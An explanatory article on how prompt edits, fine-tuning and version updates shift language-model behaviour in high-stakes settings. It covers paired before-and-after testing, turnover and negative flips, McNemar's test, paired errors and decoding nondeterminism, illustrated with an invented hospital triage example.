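# How prompt changes and fine-tuning alter language models in high-stakes use, and how paired before-and-after tests detect it

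## What is compared when a model is tested before and after a change?

In *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to choose the right scan for 100 written radiology requests, answering once in free wording and once in a fixed, machine-readable format. The fixed format lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking from 76% to 53% and raised that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 53% to 66%.

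Organisations often change the language models they use or the instructions they give them. A hospital may rewrite its model's instructions, a law firm may train a model further on its own files, or a vendor may retire an old version, so that its customers have to move to the next. Behavioural instability is an unintended shift in a model's answers, errors or conduct after such a change, which neither developer nor user wanted. Testers look for it with a paired before-and-after evaluation, in which they run the old and new setups on the same questions and compare the results item by item. Most published tests in high-stakes fields come from medicine, but the problem is the same in law, finance and public administration.

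### Models, prompts and weights

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to the text. According to Türkoğlu (2026) in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, each prediction depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly the network's nodes act on one another.

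A prompt is the text given to the model. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) divide every prompt they test into five parts: the role the model should play, the context, the details of the task, the constraints and the output format. In a finished product, much of this is in a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the operator places before the user's input and that the user usually never sees. Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but it can still change the results considerably. Türkoğlu recounts an early case in which OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 64.3% of a set of quiz questions correctly without examples and 71.2% with worked examples in the prompt.

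Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Developers first train a base model on an enormous body of text, then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of material. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, uses "fine-tuning" only for training on particular tasks and treats the adjustment to human preferences and safety requirements as a later stage, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups both under "post-training". The distinction matters little for a before-and-after test, since both kinds of training change the weights. A saved set of weights is a checkpoint, and the checkpoint from which a fine-tuned version starts is its parent. Models from one developer that share a design and a training lineage, such as GPT, Gemini or Llama, form a model family.

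Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights untouched and learns a small correction to them. Take one weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is far smaller than d or k. Training alters only A and B. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size found in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 4 adjusts 98,304. By adapting only some of the matrices at that rank, Hu and colleagues cut the saved file for each adapted GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, although anyone running it still needs the original as well.

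LoRA also makes the "before" model easy to recover. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter reproduces its parent, and subtracting BA from the adapted weights restores the parent after training. But "fine-tuned with LoRA" leaves out details that affect how well a model performs. *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind once the data exceed the adapter's capacity. LoRA also did worse when applied only to the attention matrices, which relate words to one another and are the matrices Hu and colleagues adapted. A tester therefore needs to know the adapter's rank and which layers it was applied to. The tester also needs to know which adapter is running, because one server can hold many in memory at once, each in effect a different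 model version.

The model is only one part of the system a person uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A change to any of these parts can alter the answers even if the prompt and weights stay the same. A before-and-after test therefore compares two configurations, each consisting of a model with its weights, prompt, settings and scoring.

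### The cost of a wrong answer

A use is high-stakes when a single wrong answer can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, money or legal rights, even if the questions are easy and errors are rare. The severity of the harm usually depends on which error the model makes.

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that labels each patient message "emergency" or "can wait". (The case is invented, but *Bespoke Large Language Models for Digital Triage Assistance in Mental Health Care* (2024) describes a similar real system, adapted with LoRA.) Nurses complain of false alarms, so the hospital's technical team adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to use "emergency" only where the message shows clear signs of immediate danger. The team runs the original and revised prompts on 1,000 past messages labeled by senior nurses, 50 of which are emergencies. For comparison, the last column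 of the table shows a program that always answers "can wait".

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Always "can wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms | 95 | 60 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 77% | 50% |
| Cost, if a missed emergency counts as 20 false alarms | 195 | 460 | 1,000 |

The edit improves accuracy, but the program that never raises an alarm is even more accurate. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about rare conditions. If 5% of notes record a condition, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case. Accuracy gives every error the same weight. The new prompt is better only if the hospital considers a missed emergency less than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

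Balanced accuracy, which McKinney and colleagues recommend for such cases, averages the share of emergencies the model catches and the share of other messages it correctly leaves alone. The edit's effect shows up immediately in this score, but the score also gives the two kinds of error different weights. With 950 ordinary messages and 50 emergencies, each missed emergency counts as much as 19 false alarms, a ratio set by the make-up of the test set rather than by a clinician. A team that cares more about one error than the other would do better to report the two counts separately and to write down, before anyone looks at the results, which errors could hurt a patient.

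### Four kinds of instability

The hospital's edit produced instability between prompts, meaning that the same weights gave different answers when the wording of the prompt changed. This effect can be large. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), models judged how hard the questions in Brazil's ENEM examination are, and for several models, changing the prompt style affected performance at least as much as switching to another model.

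Instability between versions or fine-tunes occurs when the model's weights change but the prompt stays the same. It can affect customers who have changed nothing, because the vendor replaces the model. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examines GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, three of the successors to GPT-5-Thinking, the model in the radiology case. The average score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 percentage points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 6% of the problems.

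A model's answers also vary from run to run, even when the tester has changed nothing. A model usually picks each next token with some randomness, so it can label the same message "emergency" on one run and "can wait" on another. The temperature setting controls the amount of randomness, but setting it to zero does not remove all the variation. Xu and Wu cite causes from earlier work, including numerical rounding, the routing of requests between parts of a model, and unannounced vendor updates. A tester who runs each prompt once will count some of this variation as an effect of the edit.

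A change can also alter behaviour outside the task being tested. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) examined small models fine-tuned to answer legal questions in Bangladesh. Besides marking the answers, it measured how often a model replied mostly in English to an exam written in Bangla, before and after fine-tuning, which a count of correct answers would not show. Türkoğlu describes a wider form of the problem, the "alignment tax". When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human preferences, its scores fell on some public language tests, and part of the loss, including in translation, remained after the developers adjusted the training to prevent it. In the triage example, the new sentence might make the assistant curter with frightened patients, and the table would not show it.

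### Changing one thing at a time

The remedy is a controlled experiment, and Xu and Wu's is a clear example. They sent 900 public test questions to each of the three GPT versions, 50 times per question, and changed only the model identifier in the request. The wording and the reasoning effort (a setting for how long the model works before it answers) stayed the same. Any difference beyond what repeated runs produce by chance is therefore due to the change of version.

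The choice of items matters, as well as keeping them the same. A question that every model always gets right, or always gets wrong, cannot reveal a change. Xu and Wu tested eleven public question sets, counting a question as mixed if at least one model answered it correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. They looked for sets in which at least 35% of the questions were mixed. In several of the best-known sets, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, only 7% to 27% were. A hospital whose archive consists mostly of textbook heart attacks would have the same problem, so it would want to include vague and borderline messages in the test too.

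McKinney and colleagues advise testers to specify a locked model version (a vendor may keep updating an unlocked one), to fix the temperature, and to send each case as a separate request so that earlier cases cannot influence later ones. They also recommend running every case several times. Where a vendor offers no temperature control, as with the three versions Xu and Wu tested, testers have to rely mainly on repeated runs to account for random variation in the output.

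The scoring method must also stay fixed. On a test of how exactly models follow instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking. When Xu and Wu marked the same responses with some tolerance for surface formatting, the gap shrank to 0.04 points. Either rule may suit a given use, but a tester who applied one before the change and the other after it could mistake the effect of switching rules for an effect of the change. The radiology figures need some caution for this reason, since software made the first comparison for the fixed-format answers, while radiologists judged all the free-text answers by hand. If another language model does the marking, McKinney and colleagues recommend using the same one throughout and choosing it from a different family than the models under test, because models can strongly prefer the outputs of their own family.

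Suppose the hospital edits its prompt in the same week that its vendor moves it to a newer model. Comparing last month's setup with this month's shows the combined effect of the two changes, but not how much each contributed. Running both prompts on both models, four runs in all, shows how the edit affects each model. If those effects differ, the two changes interact.

Interactions between prompts and fine-tuning are common enough to worry about. *Represented but misread* (2026) measured how well models' answers distinguished between cases before and after post-training. For Alibaba's Qwen3, this sensitivity fell by 0.57 on textbook summaries, but it rose by 0.10 when the researchers placed the question before the text. Of the six clear declines across models, three did not hold up under another wording of the prompt. A finding that fine-tuning damaged a model may therefore be true for only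 one prompt, so a careful tester tries at least one other before attributing the damage to the weights.

The hospital can rarely replace its own test with published scores for the two configurations. Those scores typically come from different teams, which may have used different questions, baseline prompts and marking rules. Mitra and Mahmud warn that results for prompt optimisation (the automatic rewriting of prompts to raise a score) are not directly comparable across such protocols. In one diagnostic experiment, final accuracy was 95.3% when they gave the prompt-rewriting program access to the test questions and 73.4% when they withheld them. A reader who found those two numbers in separate papers could easily attribute the 22-point gap to a better prompt, when it came from the test procedure. The hospital's own test has the same weakness if the team wrote its new sentence while reading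 through the 1,000 messages, so the team should set some messages aside before it starts editing.

The hospital also cannot compare published averages item by item. Even if two papers used identical questions and rules, it could not learn from their percentages which of its patients' messages the assistant had begun to misread.

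## What does a paired test show that two accuracy scores hide?

Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B answered 1,072 of 2,450 medical exam questions correctly, and a fine-tuned version of it answered 1,021 correctly. These totals show that accuracy fell by about two percentage points, but not how many questions had a changed result. The fine-tuned version could have lost 51 correct answers and gained none, which would change the result on 2% of the questions. It could also have missed every question the original got right and answered 1,021 others correctly, which would change the result on 85%.

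Agha and Anwar (2026), in *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning*, kept both models' answers to every question, so they could count the changes. The fine-tuned model is configuration B, one of five they trained from the same parent. The questions come from MedXpertQA, a difficult test with ten answer options per question.

| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total before |
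|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 856 | 216 (lost) | 1,072 |
| Wrong before | 165 (gained) | 1,213 | 1,378 |
| Total after | 1,021 | 1,429 | 2,450 |

A lost item, or negative flip, is one that the model answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it. A gained item, or positive flip, went the other way. Four measures follow from the table:

| Measure | Definition | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
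| Net change | (gained − lost) / all items | −51 / 2,450 = −2.08 points |
| Turnover | (gained + lost) / all items | 381 / 2,450 = 15.6% |
| Retention | stayed correct / correct before | 856 / 1,072 = 79.9% |
| Acquisition | gained / wrong before | 165 / 1,378 = 12.0% |

Net change is the difference in accuracy. The other three measures require the item-by-item results. Here they show that about one question in six got a different mark, while the score changed by two points.

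Retention is a share of the questions the parent got right, and acquisition is a share of those it got wrong, so comparing them directly can mislead. The parent was right on 44% of the questions. The fine-tuned version lost a fifth of those, which lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, and gained 12% of the remaining questions, which added 6.7 points. It would have needed an acquisition of 15.7% to match the parent's accuracy. Retention matters more when the parent is more accurate. If the parent had been right 90% of the time, the same retention would have lowered accuracy by 18 points, and no acquisition rate could have made up for it, because the parent's wrong answers would have amounted to only 10 points.

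Random guessing among the ten options would get about 10% of the parent's missed questions right. An acquisition of 12% is therefore weak evidence that configuration B learned anything new, though guessing cannot explain a retention of 80%.

### Negative flips and their two denominators

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work on "predictive churn" from 2016. The term "negative flip" comes from image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of photo software whose new version makes mistakes on a user's old photos that the previous version got right. The paper also compares two copies of one image classifier, ResNet-152, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images.

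In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues studied the same problem in large language models. They replaced the base model under a task-specific LoRA adapter, for example swapping Llama 1 for Llama 2, and retrained the adapter by the same procedure. They found negative flips across a range of tasks. Agha and Anwar instead kept the base model fixed and varied the fine-tuning.

Published figures for the "negative flip rate" are not always comparable, because researchers divide the number of lost items by different totals. Yan and colleagues and Echterhoff and colleagues divide by all items, which gives 216 / 2,450 = 8.8% for configuration B. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items that the old model answered correctly, which gives 216 / 1,072 = 20.1%, or 100% minus retention. A reader who saw these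 figures in separate papers could think one model was more than twice as unstable as the other. Multiplying the 20.1% by the old model's accuracy gives the 8.8%.

Dividing by all items also caps the negative flip rate at the new model's error rate, so an accurate model looks stable even if nearly all of its few errors are new. Yan and colleagues therefore also report a relative rate, which divides the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. The expected rate is the old model's accuracy multiplied by the new model's error rate. For configuration B, the expected rate is 25.5%, or about 625 lost items, and the actual 216 are about 35% of that.

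All these measures score each answer only as right or wrong, so they miss changes within the 1,213 questions that both versions got wrong. If an assistant used to recommend a useless drug and now recommends a dangerous one, the change does not count toward turnover. Echterhoff and colleagues propose a broader count that includes every item on which the new answer is wrong and differs from the old one. They argue that people learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes, so even replacing one mistake with another can disrupt their work.

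### McNemar's exact test

Configuration B turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, but the choice of questions would produce some imbalance by chance even if both configurations were equally accurate. McNemar's test calculates how likely an imbalance at least this large would be in that case.

1. Set aside the 2,069 items with the same mark before and after. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they carry no information about a difference between the two measurements. That leaves 381 changed items.
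2. Assume that the change had no net effect, so that each changed item was as likely to be a loss as a gain. The number of losses then behaves like the number of heads in 381 tosses of a fair coin. Its average is 190.5 and its standard deviation is √381 / 2, or about 9.8.
3. Add up the probabilities of every result at least as lopsided as 216 to 165, in either direction. The chance of exactly k losses is C(381, k) / 2³⁸¹, where C(381, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 381. The two-sided p value is twice the sum of these chances from k = 216 to k = 381.

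The p value is 0.010, so a fair coin would give a split this uneven about once in a hundred tries. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama, uses this exact calculation. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* uses a common approximation, which divides (|lost − gained| − 1)² by the number of changed items and looks up the result in a chi-square table. For configuration B this gives 50² / 381 = 6.56 and again a p value of 0.010. The exact calculation is safer when only a handful of items change.

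The matched odds ratio measures the imbalance between losses and gains. Here it is 216 / 165 = 1.31, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.60, so the fine-tuned version lost about 131 items for every 100 it gained. Its error rate rose only from 56.2% to 58.3%, so the ratio does not mean that it became 31% more likely to make a mistake. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of unchanged items. It should be reported with the counts, because the same 216 losses and 165 gains would also give 1.31 on a test of 25,000 questions, where they would affect a much smaller share of the items.

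The 216 losses on these 2,450 questions were observed directly, so no significance test is needed to establish them. The p value concerns other questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explicitly assumes that the questions on a test are a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. Agha and Anwar advise readers to take their p values as descriptive, because they had used MedXpertQA results from earlier configurations to design later ones.

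McNemar's test also gives every changed item the same weight, so a dangerous prompt can look like an improvement. Suppose the new prompt's only effects in the invented triage case were 15 more missed emergencies and 35 fewer false alarms. The new prompt would look significantly better across all 1,000 messages, with a p value of about 0.007. But it would do significantly worse on the 50 emergencies, with 15 losses, no gains and a p value below 0.001. A hospital should therefore make a separate two-by-two table for each kind of error it cares about.

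### Why pairing adds power

Suppose an analyst has only the two accuracies and treats them as independent samples, as if each model had been tested on different questions. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p) / n), here about 1.00 point for each model. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.00² + 1.00²), or about 1.41 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated difference, from −4.9 to +0.7 points. Because the interval includes zero, the analyst would report no detectable loss.

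The paired calculation scores each question as +1 if gained, −1 if lost and 0 if unchanged. The mean of these scores is the net change, and their variance is the turnover minus the square of the net change:

SE = √((0.1555 − 0.0208²) / 2,450) = 0.0080

That is 0.80 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.6 to −0.5. Only the paired analysis detects the loss.

The paired test is more precise because both models answer the same questions. Some questions are easy for both models and some are hard for both. In an unpaired comparison, this variation in difficulty adds noise, because one model might get easier questions than the other. Pairing removes that noise. An unpaired comparison would need about 7,700 questions per model to match the paired test's precision.

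Miller expresses the gain through the correlation between the two models' scores:

SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

The correlation between configuration B and its parent is 0.68. Miller expects a positive correlation even between unrelated models, so pairing adds precision without more test questions. He urges developers to publish the correlation so that others can calculate the paired error without the individual answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) reports from more than 100,000 pairs of models that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's accuracy. That rule of thumb would give 1.00 point here, but the actual paired error is smaller, as expected for a model and its own fine-tune.

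Pairing can determine whether an experiment on a small test is worth running. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models can reliably detect a difference of about 11 points, and a paired one about 8. Averaging several answers to each problem in a paired comparison lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

Two published percentages are sometimes enough to show that a change is statistically significant. For GPT-5-Thinking's fall from 76 to 53 out of 100 in the radiology experiment, McNemar's p value cannot exceed about 0.01, however its correct answers before and after overlap. But the percentages alone cannot show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 53 to 66 is significant. With 13 gains and no losses, the p value would be far below 0.001, whereas with 47 gains and 34 losses it would be about 0.18.

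### Ratings and other graded scores

Many outputs in high-stakes work, such as discharge summaries, have no single right answer, and evaluators rate them on a scale. The tester can still pair these ratings by subtracting each item's old score from its new one and analysing the differences. *MameLoshnLM* does this with a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its standard error.

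McKinney and colleagues list the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for ratings on an ordered scale, where the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. The tester drops the items whose ratings did not change, ranks the rest by the size of the change, and adds up the ranks of the improvements and of the declines separately. If the prompt change or fine-tuning had no effect, the two sums should be similar.

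Using ranks limits the influence of a few extreme values, which is useful if those values are data errors but risky if they reflect real patients. Suppose five summaries improve by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and a sixth gets 20 points worse. The improvements have a rank sum of 15 and the decline has a rank of 6, so the ranks favour improvement even though the average score fell. A decline of only 6 points would have had the same rank. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest figures that keep more of this detail: the share of items that improved, the share that got worse, and the average size of the change in each group. With a finely graded score, nearly every item changes a little, so a tester also needs to decide in advance how large a decline matters.

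The bootstrap works with almost any score. A computer draws a new test set of the same size from the original items, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. The computer must draw each item with both its before and after scores, or the benefit of pairing is lost. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs of a coding model looked indistinguishable on 500 software tasks under an unpaired bootstrap. Under a paired bootstrap, their difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. It rose to 3.5 when Wang also averaged each task's results over five neighbouring checkpoints.

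Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases, because the simple standard-error formula gives the same answer when there are many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept that formula for tests with thousands of items but find that it estimates uncertainty poorly below a few hundred. Configuration B's 2,450 questions are easily enough for the formula, but the 100 radiology requests are too few. For right-or-wrong results on a test that small, McNemar's exact test avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on the formula.

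### Items that come in groups

The calculations so far assume that the items are independent, but often they aren't. A test may contain five questions about one patient, or several wordings of one question. If a model misreads the patient's record, it may get all five questions wrong.

Treating such items as independent makes a result look far more certain than it is. Suppose MedXpertQA had consisted of groups of five questions that always changed together. The 216 losses and 165 gains would then amount to about 43 lost groups and 33 gained ones, and McNemar's p value would rise from 0.010 to about 0.30. Miller measured the effect on real tests with Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, allowing for groups raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On MGSM, which poses the same mathematics problems in several languages,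 the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

The correction for a paired comparison is short. Write d for an item's difference in score and d̄ for the average difference over all n items. For each group, add up the values of d − d̄ and square the total. Then

SE = (1 / n) × √(sum of the squared group totals)

If the items in a group tend to change in the same direction, their deviations add up before they are squared, and the standard error grows. It stays close to the ordinary paired standard error if the items change independently. A bootstrap can account for the grouping by resampling whole groups, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach for questions with several paraphrases.

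Another option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the change while allowing difficulty to vary between groups. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend such models, partly because the models also estimate each item's difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) applies them to grouped questions. For three or more language models tested on the same independent questions, it uses repeated-measures analysis of variance, which reduces to the paired t-test when there are only two.

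### Several comparisons at once

Agha and Anwar compared five fine-tuned versions with the parent model. Even if none of the five truly differed from it, five independent tests would have had about a 23% chance of producing at least one p value below 0.05. A hospital that tries a dozen wordings of a prompt and reports only the best one also risks mistaking chance for a real improvement.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every p value by the number of comparisons. For configuration B that gives about 0.05, right at the threshold. Agha and Anwar used Holm's method, which is less strict but gives the same protection against even one false alarm. It sorts the p values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the first by five, the second by four and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. Configuration B has the fourth-smallest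 p value, so its 0.010 is multiplied by two, which gives about 0.021 when calculated from the unrounded value. Configuration E, the third-smallest, has an adjusted value of 0.028, so configuration B's is raised to 0.028 as well.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict, limiting the expected share of false alarms among the results an analyst declares significant. It would give configuration B about 0.013. It suits a broad search for possible problems, where a tester will check each one again anyway. Holm's method fits better when a single false finding could decide whether a model goes into use. *evalci* offers both and applies the correction to every pair of models it compares, including any the user would have left out of the write-up.

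Splitting the results into subgroups quickly increases the number of comparisons. Agha and Anwar ran 85 tests on separate medical categories. The smallest p value, for configuration D's retention on questions about the skeletal system, rose from 0.004 to 0.31 after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, this result would have looked like a specific weakness in orthopaedics.

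### When a difference is not significant

Configuration D was the only one of the five whose accuracy loss on MedXpertQA was not significant (p = 0.080). It was also the closest to the parent, 1.55 points below. Yet it lost 242 items that the parent had answered correctly and gained 204 that the parent had missed, a turnover of 18.2%, higher than configuration B's. Some of the excess came from answers that hit a length limit, but turnover was still 14.5% without them. On 500 questions from another medical test, MedMCQA, configuration D gained 40 items and lost 42. The net change was far from significant (p = 0.912), even though the marks on 82 questions had changed.

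McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between losses and gains. If a model loses 500 items and gains 500 others, the p value is 1. A high p value is therefore not evidence that a user will get the same answers as before.

A nonsignificant difference is only weak evidence that accuracy is unchanged. Configuration D's net change on MedMCQA was −0.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +3, so the data are compatible with a three-point loss. A very small test with only five changed items can't reach significance at the usual 0.05 level, because the p value is at least 0.06 even if all five are losses. Conversely, McKinney and colleagues point out that a trivial difference can be statistically significant on a very large test.

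To show that accuracy is practically unchanged, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester sets the largest tolerable difference in advance, say two points either way, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference (usually 90%) lies within those bounds. With these bounds, configuration D would fail on MedMCQA, where the 90% interval runs from −3.4 to +2.6. Agha and Anwar ran no equivalence test and explicitly decline to call their similar-scoring versions equivalent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets its bounds in advance and compares two samples from the same unchanged model to check that the method finds no difference where none exists.

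An equivalence test on accuracy still measures only the net change, so the model with 500 losses and 500 gains could pass it if the test set is large enough. A hospital that wants its staff to be able to keep relying on familiar answers must also limit how many items change from right to wrong.

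## How much of a measured difference comes from the measurement itself?

Before the hospital limits how many items may change from right to wrong, it needs to know how many would change if it left the assistant alone. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, and each run is a fresh attempt. Two runs of this unchanged model get different marks on a question if the first is right and the second wrong, or the other way round. The chance of that is

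0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

On 1,000 questions, the comparison would show about 90 items lost and 90 gained, even though nothing had changed. That 18% turnover is higher than the 15.6% between configuration B and its parent. Agha and Anwar used settings meant to make a model give the same answer each time, so their baseline should be well below 18%, but they don't report a second run of the parent that would show how far below.

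Scoring can also add false changes. For example, a new prompt may lead the model to word a correct answer in a way the scoring program can't read.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

At each step, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The software turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j)

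Here z is the logit and T is the temperature. If the logits of the top two tokens differ by 1, the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, and 148 times as likely at 0.2. At a temperature of 0 the formula is undefined, so the software always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

Lowering the temperature makes answers vary less but not necessarily more accurate. ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, took a 100-question exam at different temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, its wording became more varied but its accuracy barely changed. Accuracy fell steeply only above 1. A tester can therefore use greedy decoding (temperature 0) to reduce noise, but only if the finished product will use it too, because testing the hospital's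 assistant at 0 when it runs at 0.7 examines a different configuration.

### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Greedy decoding removes the deliberate randomness, but the logits can still vary slightly. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Just above 1, the numbers bfloat16 can store are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is less than half the gap and gets rounded away.

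The rounding errors depend on the order of the additions. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software may add the numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines, explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. The same message from a nurse could get a different answer because the server was busier.

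These differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers diverged from that point, because every later token depends on the text before it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds the same pattern across several models and processors. The variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

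Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes the chosen token. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on the same text alone and in batches of 32. Of 32,640 predictions, 62 (0.19%) changed, and in every case the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Running each text alone a second time changed no predictions, so batching had to be the cause.

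If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, about 43% of 300-token answers would contain at least one change. On a set of school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of outputs differed somewhere when the batch size was 32 instead of 1. They then fine-tuned the model to separate its top two tokens more clearly, which reduced the share to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Many of the differing outputs would still have reached the same final answer, so these percentages overstate the effect on scores.

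A quick check can miss the effect of batching. For one model, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two logits in over half of the predictions. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt to Qwen3-8B produced the same output alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of 8 the output changed from the 58th token onward.

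Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware setups, which combined two processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024, 16-bit | MATH500, 16-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
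| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15-point spread on AIME amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the spread is about 0.8 to 1.6 points. The two DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives a small difference more chances to grow. All four models are small by today's standards, so the figures may not carry over to the much larger models that vendors host.

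Calculating with 32-bit numbers removes nearly all the variation, and so does software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. Both are slower. In a benchmark that ICLR Blogposts cites, a task that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the order fixed, and 42 after some optimisation. A hospital that runs its own model can accept the slowdown, but a customer of a hosted service usually doesn't have that choice.

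If the hospital ran its old prompt in March and its new one in April, an unannounced update to the hosted model between the runs would look like an effect of the edit. To prevent this, the team can alternate between the two prompts over the same few days, then rerun the old prompt at the end and compare the results with its first run. A larger difference than usual between those two runs would suggest that something changed in the vendor's service.

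### A baseline from the unchanged configuration

Accuracy alone can't tell a tester how much turnover to expect from an unchanged model. All three models below are 90% accurate on average.

| How the model reaches 90% | Turnover between two identical runs |
|---|---|
| A 90% chance on every question | 18% |
| Always right on 80% of questions, a coin toss on the rest | 10% |
| Always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 0% |

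Finding the baseline requires running the old configuration twice and comparing the runs item by item, which shows how often outputs differ without any edit. If two runs of the old triage prompt differ on 3% of messages and the new prompt differs from the old on 4%, the edit has changed very little.

It is better still to run the new configuration twice as well, because a change can make a model more or less erratic. Write p for the old configuration's chance of answering an item correctly and q for the new one's. The expected turnover on that item is

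p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

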